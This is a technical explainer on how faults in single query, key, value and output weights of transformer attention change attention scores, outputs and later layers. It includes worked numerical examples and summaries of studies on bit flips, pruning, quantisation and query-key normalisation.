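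The error now depends on the distance between the tokens. The fastest pair of coordinates turns by one radian per token. Suppose the current token and the token three positions back both have keys with a 1 in coordinate $i$ and a 0 in coordinate $i'$. A fault in this pair that raises the current token's score lowers the earlier token's score by almost as much, because the cosine of 3 radians is −0.99. In the slowest pairs, $\varphi$ stays near zero over a text of ordinary length, so the simple formula is accurate.

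### Which tokens and heads the error reaches

Within its own layer, a fault in $W_Q$ disturbs the attention only of tokens whose own feature $x_j(t)$ is not zero. A fault in $W_K$ makes the key of each token $u$ wrong in proportion to $x_j(u)$. This can disturb the attention of later tokens, even those whose own feature $x_j(t)$ is zero, because they compare their queries with the wrong keys.

Because of the causal mask, the effect of a query or key error depends on the token's position. In a text of $N$ tokens, the query at position $t$ is compared with $t$ keys, while the key at position $u$ is compared with $N-u+1$ queries. An error in the first token's query has no effect, because that token can attend only to itself, but an error in its key can change the attention weights for every later query. Reloading a correct copy of $W_K$ halfway through the text does not repair the keys already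 in the cache.

In grouped-query attention, a wrong key coordinate enters the scores of every query head that shares the key, which is four heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Each head multiplies the error by its own $q_i(t)$, so the same fault can raise a token's score in one head and lower it in another.

### From scores to attention weights

The softmax multiplies each token's share by the exponential of its score change and then rescales the shares so that they sum to 1:

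$$a'_{t,u} = \frac{a_{t,u}\, e^{\Delta s_{t,u}}}{\sum_{v \le t} a_{t,v}\, e^{\Delta s_{t,v}}}$$

For small changes this simplifies to

$$\Delta a_{t,u} \approx a_{t,u}\Big(\Delta s_{t,u} - \sum_{v \le t} a_{t,v}\,\Delta s_{t,v}\Big).$$

A token gains attention weight if its score rises by more than the weighted average of all the score changes. The derivative of the attention weights $a$ with respect to the scores is the matrix $\text{Diag}(a) - a a^\top$. This matrix multiplies the size of an error by at most one half, a fact Baek (2026) uses in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*. If the score changes of one query have a combined size of 0.01 (the square root of the sum of their squares), its attention weights change by at most 0.005 in the same measure. The worst case occurs when two tokens each hold half the weight.

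The derivative predicts the effects of rounding and noise well, but it predicts the effects of exponent flips poorly. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) gives an example with two keys, which have scores $\sin\theta$ and 0 and values 1 and 0. As $\theta$ grows from zero, the head's output changes by exactly $1/(1+e^{-\sin\theta}) - 1/2$, whereas the derivative predicts a change of $\theta/4$. At $\theta = \pi/2$, the true change is 0.231 and the prediction is 0.393. At $\theta = \pi$, the true change is 0 and the prediction is 0.785.

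The direction of a large change in an attention score matters as much as its size. Suppose a token attends equally to 1,000 tokens and one of their keys is wrong. If the error raises that key's score by 10, its weight goes from 0.001 to 0.957, leaving 0.043 for the other 999 tokens combined. If the error lowers the score by 10, the weight falls to almost zero and the other 999 weights each rise by 0.1%.

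An equal change to all of a query's scores does not affect the softmax output. A query fault therefore does no harm if coordinate $i$ is the same in every visible key, and a key fault does no harm if feature $j$ is the same for every visible token. The effect of a fault depends on how much these values vary from token to token. Rotary embeddings weaken this protection because they make the error depend on the distance between tokens even when the keys match.

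A key bias adds the same number to coordinate $i$ of every key. Without rotary embeddings, a fault in the bias therefore shifts all of a query's scores equally, and the shift cancels in the softmax. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) both note this. In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) tested the effect on classifiers built from RoBERTa-large, a language model without rotary embeddings. They replaced every key bias with a random number between −5 and 5, and accuracy on three tasks stayed the same to four decimal places. Doing the same to the query biases cut accuracy on the sentiment task from 96.4% to 70.1%, and random value biases did more damage.

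With rotary embeddings, the key bias no longer cancels, because the model rotates it along with the rest of the key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) shows that the difference between the scores for keys at positions $a$ and $b$ contains the term $(R_a - R_b)\,b_K$ multiplied by the query. A fault in the bias therefore favours some distances over others, strongly in the dimension pairs that rotate quickly and hardly at all in those that rotate slowly.

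Even without rotary embeddings, a key bias cancels exactly only in exact arithmetic. Float16 numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are 1 apart, so adding a bias of 1,311 to a key coordinate rounds away the coordinate's fractional part, which holds most of its information about the token.

**Saturation.** When one token has nearly all the attention weight, small score errors have almost no effect. The derivative of a token's weight with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.001 at a weight of 0.999. A head that concentrates on one token, such as the first token of the text, therefore tolerates noise well. But an error larger than the gap between its highest score and the rest can move nearly all the weight to another token. If the highest score leads by 7 and a fault lowers it by 14, the token with the second-highest score gets the same near-total weight.

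### When the scores vanish or grow without limit

If a fault zeroes all of a head's share of $W_Q$, the head's queries and attention scores are all zero. The softmax then gives all visible tokens equal weight, so the token at position 1,000 averages 1,000 values, each with a weight of 0.001. Zeroing a key head has the same effect on every query head in its group. If the model has query biases and only $W_Q$ is zeroed, all tokens have the same query (before any rotation), but attention need not be uniform.

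As $|\delta|$ grows without limit, a query fault moves all of token $t$'s attention weight to the visible tokens with the largest $k_i(u)$ if $\delta\, x_j(t)$ is positive, and to those with the smallest $k_i(u)$ if it is negative. Two tokens in the same text can therefore attend to opposite extremes of $k_i$ if their values of $x_j(t)$ have opposite signs. For a key fault, the weight goes to the visible tokens with the largest $x_j(u)$ if $\delta\, q_i(t)$ is positive, and to those with the smallest if it is negative. If several tokens tie for the largest or smallest value, they split the weight in the same ratio as before the fault, because the fault changes their scores equally.

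In all these cases, the head's output remains a weighted average of the values. Namazifar and colleagues call it a convex combination, so each output coordinate lies between the smallest and largest entries of the visible values in that coordinate. The output can therefore move by no more than the greatest distance between two visible values, however large $\delta$ is. This limit does not apply to value faults. It also fails if the scores overflow to infinity, since the softmax may then return invalid numbers.

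### The worked example with a fault

The earlier example used identity matrices for all three projections and the tokens $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and, later, $(1,0)$. In two separate experiments, a fault raises the entry in row 1, column 2 from 0 to 8, first in $W_Q$ and then in $W_K$.

With the fault in $W_Q$, token 3's query becomes $(9,1)$ instead of $(1,1)$. Its dot products with the first three keys are 9, 1 and 10. Dividing these by √2 and applying softmax gives weights of 0.330, 0.001 and 0.669. Token 2 now contributes almost nothing, and the output is (0.999, 0.670) instead of (0.752, 0.752).

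With the fault in $W_K$, the query is still $(1,1)$, but the keys of tokens 2 and 3 become $(8,1)$ and $(9,1)$. The dot products are 1, 9 and 10. This time token 1 receives almost no attention, and the output is (0.670, 0.999).

| Token | Correct output | Fault in $W_Q$ | Fault in $W_K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2: (0, 1) | (0.330, 0.670) | (0.993, 0.007) | (0.330, 0.670) |
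| 3: (1, 1) | (0.752, 0.752) | (0.999, 0.670) | (0.670, 0.999) |
| 4: (1, 0) | (0.859, 0.427) | (0.859, 0.427) | (0.671, 0.995) |

The query fault acts only through feature 2 of the attending token. That feature is zero for token 4, so its output doesn't change. The key fault makes token 2's key wrong but doesn't change token 2's output, because the first coordinate of its query is zero and the error is multiplied by zero in the dot product. Token 4's own query and key are correct under the key fault, but its output changes because the cached keys of tokens 2 and 3 are wrong.

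If the entry is raised to 1,311, the value that an exponent flip gave a parameter of 0.02 in float16, token 3's output becomes (1.000, 0.670) with the query fault and (0.670, 1.000) with the key fault. These outputs differ by about 0.001 from those with the smaller fault, although the new fault is more than 160 times as large.

This happens because the query fault adds $\delta\, k_1(u)/\sqrt{2}$ to token 3's scores, and $k_1$ is 1 for tokens 1 and 3 and 0 for token 2. At $\delta = 8$ this is enough to reduce token 2's weight to about 0.001. Increasing $\delta$ further raises the scores of tokens 1 and 3 equally, so they still share the remaining weight in the same ratio as before the fault, 0.248 to 0.503. The key fault works the same way, except that tokens 2 and 3 share the weight.

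Rounding affects the output only when the entry is far larger. If the entry becomes $6.8 \times 10^{36}$, as in bfloat16, rounding removes the difference of 1 between the two largest dot products. Tokens 1 and 3 then get equal weight, and the output under the query fault is (1, 0.5).

### Ranking parameters by their effect on the scores

The score-change formulas make it possible to rank parameters by how much harm their loss would do to the scores. Ilin and Richtárik use them in this way for pruning. For each parameter, they add up the squared changes in the dot products that would follow from deleting it, over all pairs of tokens in a sample text:

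$$S^Q_{ij} = (W^Q_{ij})^2 \sum_t x_j(t)^2 \sum_u k_i(u)^2, \qquad S^K_{ij} = (W^K_{ij})^2 \sum_u x_j(u)^2 \sum_{h}\sum_t q_i^{(h)}(t)^2.$$

The index $h$ runs over the query heads that use the key head. The basic version leaves out the causal mask, the rotation and the division by √m. Wanda, an older pruning method, uses only the first two factors, the parameter's size and the size of the input feature it multiplies. The last factor is new and depends on the other projection. Replacing the squared parameter with $\delta^2$ gives the damage from an arbitrary fault.

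The method tends to spare key parameters in models with grouped-query attention because it adds up the effect of deleting a key parameter over all the query heads in a group. When Ilin and Richtárik used it to delete half of the query and key parameters in Llama 2 70B, it removed 53% of $W_Q$ but only 28% of $W_K$. In Llama 2 7B, where each query head has its own key head, the shares were 48% and 52%.

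They compared the method with Wanda on 15 models, without retraining, and measured the error in the query–key dot products on text they had not used for pruning. Their method reduced this error by an average of 60% at 50% sparsity and 45% at 80% sparsity. Perplexity usually improved as well. In Llama 2 70B at 80% sparsity, it was 3.63 on the WikiText-2 benchmark, compared with 4.55 with Wanda and 3.32 for the intact model.

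In Llama 3.1 70B at 80% sparsity, however, the dot-product error fell from 5.27% to 3.27% while perplexity rose from 4.98 to 18.89 (the intact model has 2.81). Average accuracy on seven tasks fell only slightly, from 66.6% to 65.9%. All four Llama 3 models in the comparison had higher perplexity at this sparsity than they did with Wanda. The results come from one random sample of calibration text, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to sampling.

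The formulas reliably show how far one fault disturbs the attention scores, but they are a much weaker guide to what the model loses. The worked example suggests one reason, since raising the faulty entry from 8 to 1,311 multiplies the calculated error in the scores by about 27,000 but hardly changes the output. Conversely, when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a modest error can change which one the head attends to. The formulas also treat one deletion at a time, whereas 80% sparsity removes billions of parameters whose errors interact. Ilin and Richtárik tried to bring the measure closer to real attention by adding the causal mask and the rotation and ignoring constant shifts. On Llama 3.1 70B, this lowered perplexity to 13.67, still far worse than Wanda, and reduced average accuracy to 62.6%.

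### Normalising queries and keys

A score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divided by $\sqrt{m}$. According to *QUEST* (2026), a longer query concentrates a token's attention on fewer tokens, while the length of a key scales that token's scores for all queries. A large fault saturates the softmax by making the vector it affects very long.

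Long vectors also increase ordinary rounding error. In *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) derived a worst-case bound on rounding error that grows with the norm of the product of the key and query projections. In their simulations of small transformers with random parameters, the error grew roughly in proportion to that norm in 10-layer models and to its square in 20-layer models. They recommend computing the scores and the softmax in higher precision, which reduces rounding error but doesn't correct a faulty parameter.

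Many recent models use query-key normalisation (QK-Norm), which rescales each query and key before the dot product so that its original length no longer affects the score. It is the same root-mean-square normalisation that Llama models apply to the residual vector, with separate learnt gains. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) names OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use it. With gains of 1, every query and key has length $\sqrt{m}$, so no score can exceed $\sqrt{m}$, or about 11.3 at width 128. Rotation preserves length, so the limit also holds with rotary embeddings. Under this limit, the exponent flip that changed a score by 116 could not do so.

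However, normalisation does not restore the information the query has lost. If one coordinate $i$ becomes enormous, the division shrinks the other 127 to almost nothing, and the attention scores then depend on coordinate $i$ alone. With gains of 1, each score becomes coordinate $i$ of the normalised key or its negative, which is typically of size 1. Attention therefore spreads over many tokens instead of concentrating on one or two, but it still weights them wrongly.

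In the worked example with normalisation added, token 3's correct output is (0.715, 0.715). Raising the entry of $W_Q$ to 8 changes the output to (0.859, 0.507), and raising it to 1,311 changes it to (0.872, 0.475). Token 2 keeps 13% of the attention weight even at 1,311, but the output still moves about as far as it did without normalisation because the query has lost one of its two coordinates.

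Experiments confirm that normalisation makes a model almost insensitive to errors in length. Tao and colleagues took trained models with 190 million parameters and swapped the lengths of keys between texts but kept their directions. The loss rose by 0.188 in the model with standard attention and by 0.00012 in the one with QK-Norm. Losing the information in the lengths does little harm in ordinary use. At 7 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.89 with standard attention and 2.90 with QK-Norm.

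In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) reproduced a failure in which low-precision arithmetic makes a training run collapse after many normal steps. They placed rounding errors in different parts of the model, including the feed-forward parts, and each time $W_Q$ grew out of control and the attention scores saturated. With a Llama-style design, all four runs without QK-Norm collapsed, and none of the four with it did. The errors did damage because they kept the same sign from step to step. When the researchers scrambled the signs but kept the size of the errors the same, none of four runs collapsed.

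These are errors that build up over thousands of updates, so they do not show how a finished model with QK-Norm copes with one flipped bit. For that case the argument rests on the limit of $\sqrt{m}$, which has gaps:

- The gains come after the division, so nothing limits a fault in them. As *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) points out, the gains largely determine the length of a normalised vector. A gain between 1 and 2 is also in the range where flipping the top exponent bit gives infinity or NaN.
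- Some designs normalise only one side. The attention proposed in QUEST normalises keys and leaves queries alone, so a large fault in $W_Q$ can still saturate the softmax.
- The limit of 11.3 still allows one token to have billions of times the weight of another, so a normalised head can saturate if a fault turns its queries towards a few keys.

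## Faults in value weights

A fault in $W_V$ leaves every attention weight in its layer correct, but the head applies those weights to incorrect value vectors. Because the values don't pass through a softmax, the error grows in proportion to the fault, without the limit that holds for query and key faults.

### From one parameter to the residual stream

Suppose again that the fault adds $\delta$ to the parameter in row $i$ and column $j$, this time in $W_V$. Coordinate $i$ of each token's value changes by $\delta\, x_j(u)$, and the other coordinates stay correct. The head averages the values under unchanged attention weights, so coordinate $i$ of its output at position $t$ changes by

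$$\Delta o_i(t) = \delta\, \bar{x}_j(t), \qquad \bar{x}_j(t) = \sum_{u \le t} a_{t,u}\, x_j(u).$$

Here $\bar{x}_j(t)$ is the average of feature $j$ over the visible tokens, weighted by attention. The output projection multiplies the wrong coordinate by column $i$ of the head's share of $W_O$, which we can call $w_i$. The residual stream therefore changes by

$$\Delta r_t = \delta\, \bar{x}_j(t)\, w_i.$$

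The column $w_i$ is the same for every token and text, so for a single query head, the fault always moves the residual stream along one fixed line. The text affects only how far it moves and in which direction along that line. Both formulas are exact for any $\delta$.

If the entries of $w_i$ have a typical size of 0.02 and $\bar{x}_j = 1$, flipping the sign of a parameter of 0.02 changes each entry of the residual vector by less than 0.001. Flipping its top exponent bit in float16 changes each entry by about 26. Float16 cannot store numbers above 65,504, so after the exponent flip, a feature larger than 50 makes the value infinite. Software that multiplies masked values by their attention weight of zero would then produce NaN even at earlier tokens, because zero times infinity is undefined.

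### When averaging shrinks the error

If feature $j$ is positive for some tokens and negative for others, the errors partly cancel in the average $\bar{x}_j$. For a head that attends equally to 1,000 tokens, $\bar{x}_j$ is typically about 0.03 in magnitude if the feature's values are independent across tokens, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the head attends to a single token, there is no cancellation, because $\bar{x}_j$ is that token's value of the feature.

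Attention passes on a value fault in full when the affected feature is the same for every token. By contrast, a constant feature makes a key fault harmless, provided the model doesn't use rotary embeddings.

Some features are much larger than the rest. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) studies random bit flips in OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, and traces the rare catastrophic failures to parameters that multiply one input feature. This feature reaches a magnitude of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay within 0.2. The same $\delta$ therefore does at least 30 times as much damage to a layer's output in a weight that multiplies this feature as in one that multiplies a typical neighbour.

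If value errors act linearly, the size of the input feature should help predict how much damage they do. Dewage, Pensky and De Silva (2026), in *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, rounded one attention matrix at a time in nine language models. They compared two predictors of the rise in perplexity at 3 bits. One was the relative size of the rounding error, and the other weighted each squared error by the mean square of the feature it multiplies.

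The weighting raised the median share of variance explained from 6% to 20% for value matrices, but made almost no difference for query and key matrices, where both predictors stayed near 4%. This fits the linear account, but 20% is low. The weighted measure omits the averaging over tokens, the size of $w_i$ and everything that happens in later layers.

### The worked example with a value fault

If a fault raises the entry in row 1, column 2 of $W_V$ from 0 to 8 in the earlier example, the values of tokens 2 and 3 become $(8,1)$ and $(9,1)$. Those of tokens 1 and 4 stay at $(1,0)$ because their second feature is zero. Token 3's attention weights on the first three tokens are still 0.248, 0.248 and 0.503. The weighted average of feature 2 is 0.752, so the first coordinate of token 3's output rises by $8 \times 0.752 = 6.01$.

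| Token | Correct output | Entry raised to 8 | Entry raised to 1,311 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2: (0, 1) | (0.330, 0.670) | (5.69, 0.670) | (878, 0.670) |
| 3: (1, 1) | (0.752, 0.752) | (6.77, 0.752) | (986, 0.752) |
| 4: (1, 0) | (0.859, 0.427) | (4.28, 0.427) | (561, 0.427) |

With the faulty value weight at 1,311, the first coordinate of token 3's output grows by about 985. With the same two faults in $W_Q$ or $W_K$, no coordinate of any output exceeds 1, and the larger fault does little more harm than the smaller one. The error in the value weight also reaches token 4, whose own feature 2 is zero, through the cached values of tokens 2 and 3.

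The effects of query and value faults differ much less when the faults are small. If a head of width 128 splits its attention equally between two tokens, and their values have independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the two values are about 16 apart. When the relevant feature is 1 and the two keys differ by 1 in coordinate $i$, a small query fault of size $\delta$ moves the output by about $0.35\,\delta$, and a value fault of the same size moves it by $\delta$. At $\delta = 1{,}311$, the query fault can at most shift all the attention to one token, which moves the output by about 8, while the value fault moves it by 1,311.

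### Errors in a single cached value

Experiments on the KV cache show both ends of this range. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped one bit at a time in the cached values of a system prompt that many requests to Qwen3-8B shared. Each flip corrupted one coordinate of one token's value in one layer, whereas a fault in $W_V$ affects that coordinate in every token.

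Flipping the top exponent bit made the responses incoherent at two of the three places tested. Flipping the top mantissa bit, which changes the number by 25% to 50%, didn't make them incoherent at any of 30 random places. But it changed 13% of the correct answers to programming problems and 64% of the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly where the two most likely next tokens had nearly equal probabilities.

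About 2% of the changed programming answers and 6% of the changed multiple-choice answers became wrong. On short trivia questions, only 0.5% of correct answers changed, but 59% of those became wrong. Changing which requests the server processed together altered 11% of the programming answers without any flip, so a modest error in one cached value resembles ordinary numerical noise on that task. The experiment did not include cached keys, so it can't compare keys with values.

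### Shared and zeroed value heads

In grouped-query attention, the wrong value reaches every query head in the group. Each head averages feature $j$ with its own attention weights and has its own column of $W_O$, so the total error is

$$\Delta r_t = \delta \sum_h \bar{x}_j^{(h)}(t)\, w_i^{(h)}.$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, this sum has four terms. If the four averages are equal and the columns point in unrelated directions, the combined error is about twice as long as the error from one head. The combined error's direction can now vary from token to token, because the four heads may attend to different tokens.

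If a fault instead sets a whole value head to zero, the four query heads that use it output zero, and the layer loses four of the 32 terms it normally adds to the residual stream. The attention weights are still correct, but the values they average are all zero. A zeroed query head, by contrast, still adds the unweighted average of the visible values, which may be misleading. The damage from either fault is bounded, so zeroing a value head usually does far less harm than an exponent flip in one of its parameters.

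Some proposed hardware exploits this difference. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) simulates a low-voltage chip that checks its running sum after every four multiplications and discards those four products if the check fails, so an error of any size becomes a small omission. Ordinary models still deteriorated rapidly when these omissions occurred at random throughout their matrix products. Models of up to about a billion parameters that were trained with the omissions lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training. The faults affected both attention and feed-forward calculations, so the results do not show how much of the damage came through the values.

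### Faults in the output projection

A fault in $W_O$ also escapes the softmax. If it adds $\delta$ to the parameter in row $p$ and column $i$, only entry $p$ of the residual vector changes:

$$\Delta r_p(t) = \delta\, o_i(t).$$

With $o_i = 1$ and $\delta = 1{,}311$, that one entry changes by 1,311. A value fault of the same size, with $\bar{x}_j = 1$, changes the residual vector by a similar length, about 1,680, but across all 4,096 entries. In the worked example the two faults have identical effects, because $W_O$ and $W_V$ are both identity matrices and they affect the output only through their product.

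A faulty $W_V$, like a faulty $W_K$, puts errors in its layer's cache that remain after the parameter is repaired. A faulty $W_O$ leaves its own layer's cache correct, but later layers will already have stored keys and values computed from the wrong residual stream.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *ReaLM* that errors in the results of the output projection were much more harmful than errors in queries, keys or values. They flipped high-order bits in the results of 8-bit matrix multiplications in OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B, so the faults were in the computation, not the stored weights. They attribute the difference to the normalisation that follows the output projection, where one huge number distorts the scale used to divide all the others. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) repeats this ranking and explanation.

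The explanation seems incomplete for values, because a huge error in a value passes through $W_O$ and reaches the same normalisation. The number format probably explains the rest. In the *ReaLM* experiments, the software rounded keys back to 8 bits, which capped the largest errors, but kept the output projection's results in floating point. If it also rounded values, no value error could exceed the 8-bit range. The finding may therefore not hold for a model that keeps its values in float16 or bfloat16.

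### Designs that build keys and values from one vector

A fault can make attention weights wrong without making values wrong, or the reverse, when $W_K$ and $W_V$ are separate matrices. In multi-head latent attention, all heads derive their keys and values from one compressed vector per token, so a fault in the compression matrix can disturb the keys and values of every head at once. A fault in one of the matrices that expand this vector affects only one head's keys or only its values.

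DeepSeek (2026), in its report on the DeepSeek-V4 models, goes further. These models combine the vectors of several tokens into one compressed entry, and every query head in the layer uses that entry as both key and value. Let $c_u$ be a correct entry, $e_u$ its error, and $a'$ the attention weights after the fault. A head's output then changes by

$$\Delta o_t = \sum_u a'_{t,u}\, e_u + \sum_u (a'_{t,u} - a_{t,u})\, c_u.$$

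The first sum is the error from a value fault, and the second is the error from a key fault. One wrong parameter causes both errors in every query head.

DeepSeek-V4, however, normalises each entry just before attention, which limits value errors in a way the standard design does not. DeepSeek (2026) works out the limit for a later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its entries have 512 numbers and its largest learnt gain is about 1, so neither an entry's length nor any single number in it can exceed about $\sqrt{512}$, or 22.6. The largest number the developers observed in training was around 10. A fault in the compression matrix therefore cannot push one coordinate of a head's output to 986, the value it reached in the worked example.

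The limit does not cover faults in the gains or the output projection. As with query-key normalisation, one enormous number also shrinks the others to almost nothing, so the entry loses most of the information it held as both a key and a value.

In V4.1-Flash, such an error can spread in more ways. Some layers reuse an earlier layer's entries instead of computing their own, so a wrong entry enters their attention directly. The model also selects up to 512 entries for each query by comparing the query with short keys computed from the same entries. A single fault can therefore change, in several layers, which entries the model selects, how much weight they get and what it copies from them.

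### What the next layer receives

In the standard design, a value fault starts to affect attention weights one layer later, through the error $\delta\,\bar{x}_j(t)\,w_i$ in the residual stream. If we leave out normalisation and the feed-forward part, a head there with query projection $W_Q'$ receives a query error of

$$\Delta q'_t = \delta\, \bar{x}_j(t)\, W_Q' w_i,$$

and its key error has the same form. Elhage and colleagues call products such as $W_Q' W_O$ virtual weights, because they connect two layers as if directly. They note that heads are narrow compared with the residual stream and can write to separate parts of it without interacting. If $W_Q'$ maps the direction $w_i$ to almost zero, the fault hardly changes that head's queries, while another head in the same layer may depend heavily on that direction.

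Normalisation stops the next layer's input from growing without limit, but it also shrinks the correct features. In the worked example, again without the feed-forward part, token 3 should enter the next layer as (1, 1). It enters as (1.38, 0.31) when the faulty entry is 8, and as (1.41, 0.003) when the entry is 1,311.

### Whether value faults are always worse

For a large enough $\delta$, a value fault does more damage to its layer's output than a query or key fault, unless the design normalises the values or $\bar{x}_j$ is close to zero. For moderate $\delta$, a query or key fault can do more damage, because a value fault changes one coordinate of what the head copies, while a key fault can make the head copy something else entirely.

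Suppose a text mentions a red key for the safe and a blue key for the door, and the model must complete "The safe opens with the key that is". One head copies whichever of the two colour words it attends to. Elhage and colleagues describe heads of this kind, which attend to an earlier token and raise the probability of a related next token. Assume that full attention to a colour word raises its final score by 5 and that the rest of the model contributes equally to both colours' scores.

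The correct attention score of "red" is 1 higher than that of "blue", so the head gives them weights of 0.731 and 0.269. This makes the final score of "red" higher by $5 \times 0.462 = 2.31$, so between the two words the model gives "red" a probability of 91%.

In this example, flipping the exponent bit worth 4 raises a parameter from 0.02 to 0.32. The parameter multiplies a feature that is 6 at "red" and 0 at "blue", and the query coordinate is −12.

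- In $W_K$, the flip lowers the attention score of "red" by $0.30 \times 6 \times 12 / \sqrt{128} = 1.91$. The weights become 0.287 and 0.713, and the probability of "red" falls to 11%. The model now answers "blue".
- In $W_V$, the flip adds $0.30 \times 0.731 \times 6 = 1.32$ to one coordinate of the head's output. If all 128 coordinates contribute equally to the 5 points, with a typical size of 1, this shifts the final score by about 0.05. The probability of "red" stays at about 91%.

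This calculation uses chosen numbers, including an unusually large feature and query coordinate. With ordinary values, the same flip would barely change the attention score. The value fault would also do more harm if coordinate $i$ distinguished strongly between the two colours.

Values that nearly cancel also make a head sensitive to score errors. If a head attends equally to two tokens whose values in some coordinate are 10 and −10, the correct output in that coordinate is 0. Moving a tenth of the total attention from the second token to the first raises it to 2. Baek bounds the relative error of attention under rounding, and the bound grows as the head's output becomes small compared with the values it averages.

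## How the error travels through later layers and tokens

Once a faulty attention layer has added its output to the residual stream, the error can stay at the same token position through the remaining layers, or later attention layers can copy it to other positions. During generation, it can also persist in the KV cache and in the generated text. Whether the error changes the model's answer depends on its size, the token where it starts and how many layers remain.

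### Addition and normalisation

Let $r$ be a token's correct residual vector and $e$ the error. Later layers add their outputs to $r + e$, so $e$ disappears only if some layer's output cancels it. Other heads sometimes do this. If the layers make $r$ longer while $e$ stays the same, the relative error shrinks.

Before each attention or feed-forward part, the model normalises the sum. With root-mean-square normalisation and gains of 1, a small error changes the normalised vector by

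$$\Delta x \approx \frac{1}{\text{rms}(r)}\left(e - \frac{r \cdot e}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\, r\right).$$

The second term removes the part of $e$ that is parallel to $r$, so an error that only lengthens $r$ has no effect. The rest of the error is divided by the typical size of the entries of $r$. If that size is 1, an error of 0.006 in every entry changes the next layer's input by about 0.6%. A value fault causes an error of roughly this size when it flips the exponent bit worth 4 in a parameter of 0.02.

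A large error also shrinks the correct part of the vector. Suppose all 4,096 entries should be 1 and a fault in $W_O$ adds a large number to one of them.

| Error in one entry | Normalisation divides by | Wrong entry afterwards | Other entries, relative to their correct size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 10.8 | 99% |
| 100 | 1.87 | 54.1 | 54% |
| 1,311 | 20.5 | 63.9 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 156 | 64.0 | 0.6% |

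After normalisation, no entry can exceed $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, and the wrong entry of 1,311 becomes almost 64. The token's next query is then about 64 times the column of $W_Q$ that multiplies this entry, plus a twentieth of the correct query. Its key and value are distorted in the same way, so the token's real content hardly affects what it attends to or what other tokens copy from it.

This damage lasts because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised vector. Outputs of ordinary size cannot cancel an error of 1,311, so every later normalisation also divides the useful features by about 20.

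In experiments by Xie and colleagues, one large error placed in a vector before normalisation dramatically changed the other elements afterwards. *ReaLM* also notes that a few outliers dominate the mean and standard deviation of hidden vectors even without a fault. An error well below a token's existing outliers therefore barely changes the divisor, so the table overstates the effect of moderate errors in such vectors. Models with the older LayerNorm, such as OPT, also subtract the mean, so an error of 1,311 would shift every other entry by 0.32 before the division.

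Small errors do the most harm in vectors whose entries vary little. Baek bounds the rounding error of LayerNorm by a term roughly proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries, when $\sigma^2$ is well above the small constant that prevents division by zero.

### From one token to the others

A wrong residual vector at position $u$ gives that token a wrong key and value in the next layer. Every later token can attend to them, but the causal mask keeps them from affecting earlier tokens. A fault that corrupts one token's query, and therefore only that token's output in that layer, can thus reach all later tokens in the next layer. A wrong parameter usually disturbs many tokens in the layer where it occurs.

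A later token that gives position $u$ an attention weight of 0.01 receives 1% of the error in $u$'s value, apart from any change in the attention weights. Errors therefore spread furthest from tokens that many others attend to. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) measured how strongly each of 256 input tokens affected the output of Gemma-2B, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Only 5 to 10 tokens had a large influence, and the first and last tokens consistently had the most. The measure uses gradients, so it describes the effects of small disturbances.

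No later layer can spread an error in the last layer's feed-forward part to other tokens. The feed-forward output at each token affects only the prediction at that position, and a model answering a prompt uses only the prediction at the last token. An error at an earlier prompt token therefore has no effect on the answer, while an error at the last token affects it directly.

### Whether errors grow with depth

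Each attention or feed-forward part changes the residual vector from $r_\ell$ to $r_\ell + f_\ell(r_\ell)$. A small error then evolves as

$$e_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\, e_\ell,$$

where the matrix $J_\ell$ holds the derivatives of $f_\ell$. If $J_\ell$ stretches no vector by more than a factor $\rho_\ell$, the error grows by at most $1 + \rho_\ell$. Baek multiplies these factors to bound the relative rounding error at the output:

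$$\frac{\lVert e_L \rVert}{\lVert r_L \rVert} \lesssim \epsilon \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{M_\ell}{\lVert r_L \rVert} \prod_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (1+\rho_k).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the relative precision of the number format and $M_\ell$ measures how much rounding error layer $\ell$ creates. The bound leaves out terms in $\epsilon^2$ and higher. A single hardware fault adds error in only one layer, but later layers carry it forward in the same way.

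The bound depends heavily on $\rho$. Over 31 later layers, it allows an error to grow 19-fold if every $\rho_k$ is 0.1 and about 290,000-fold if every $\rho_k$ is 0.5.

Real errors usually grow less than this, because layers stretch different directions. Suppose each of two layers doubles errors in one direction and leaves perpendicular errors unchanged. If the two directions are the same, an error along them grows fourfold, but if they are perpendicular, no error grows more than twofold. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that training tends to make individual layers of Pythia, a family of small open models, stretch disturbances more, but that the directions stretched by consecutive layers also become less aligned.

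Baek tested a practical version of the bound on GPT-2. Its predictions correlated positively with the measured error in all 18 runs and were better than predictions without the growth factors in 17. This supports the idea that later layers carry errors forward. However, the predicted ranking of layers had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the measured ranking, so the bound is a weak guide to which layer causes the error.

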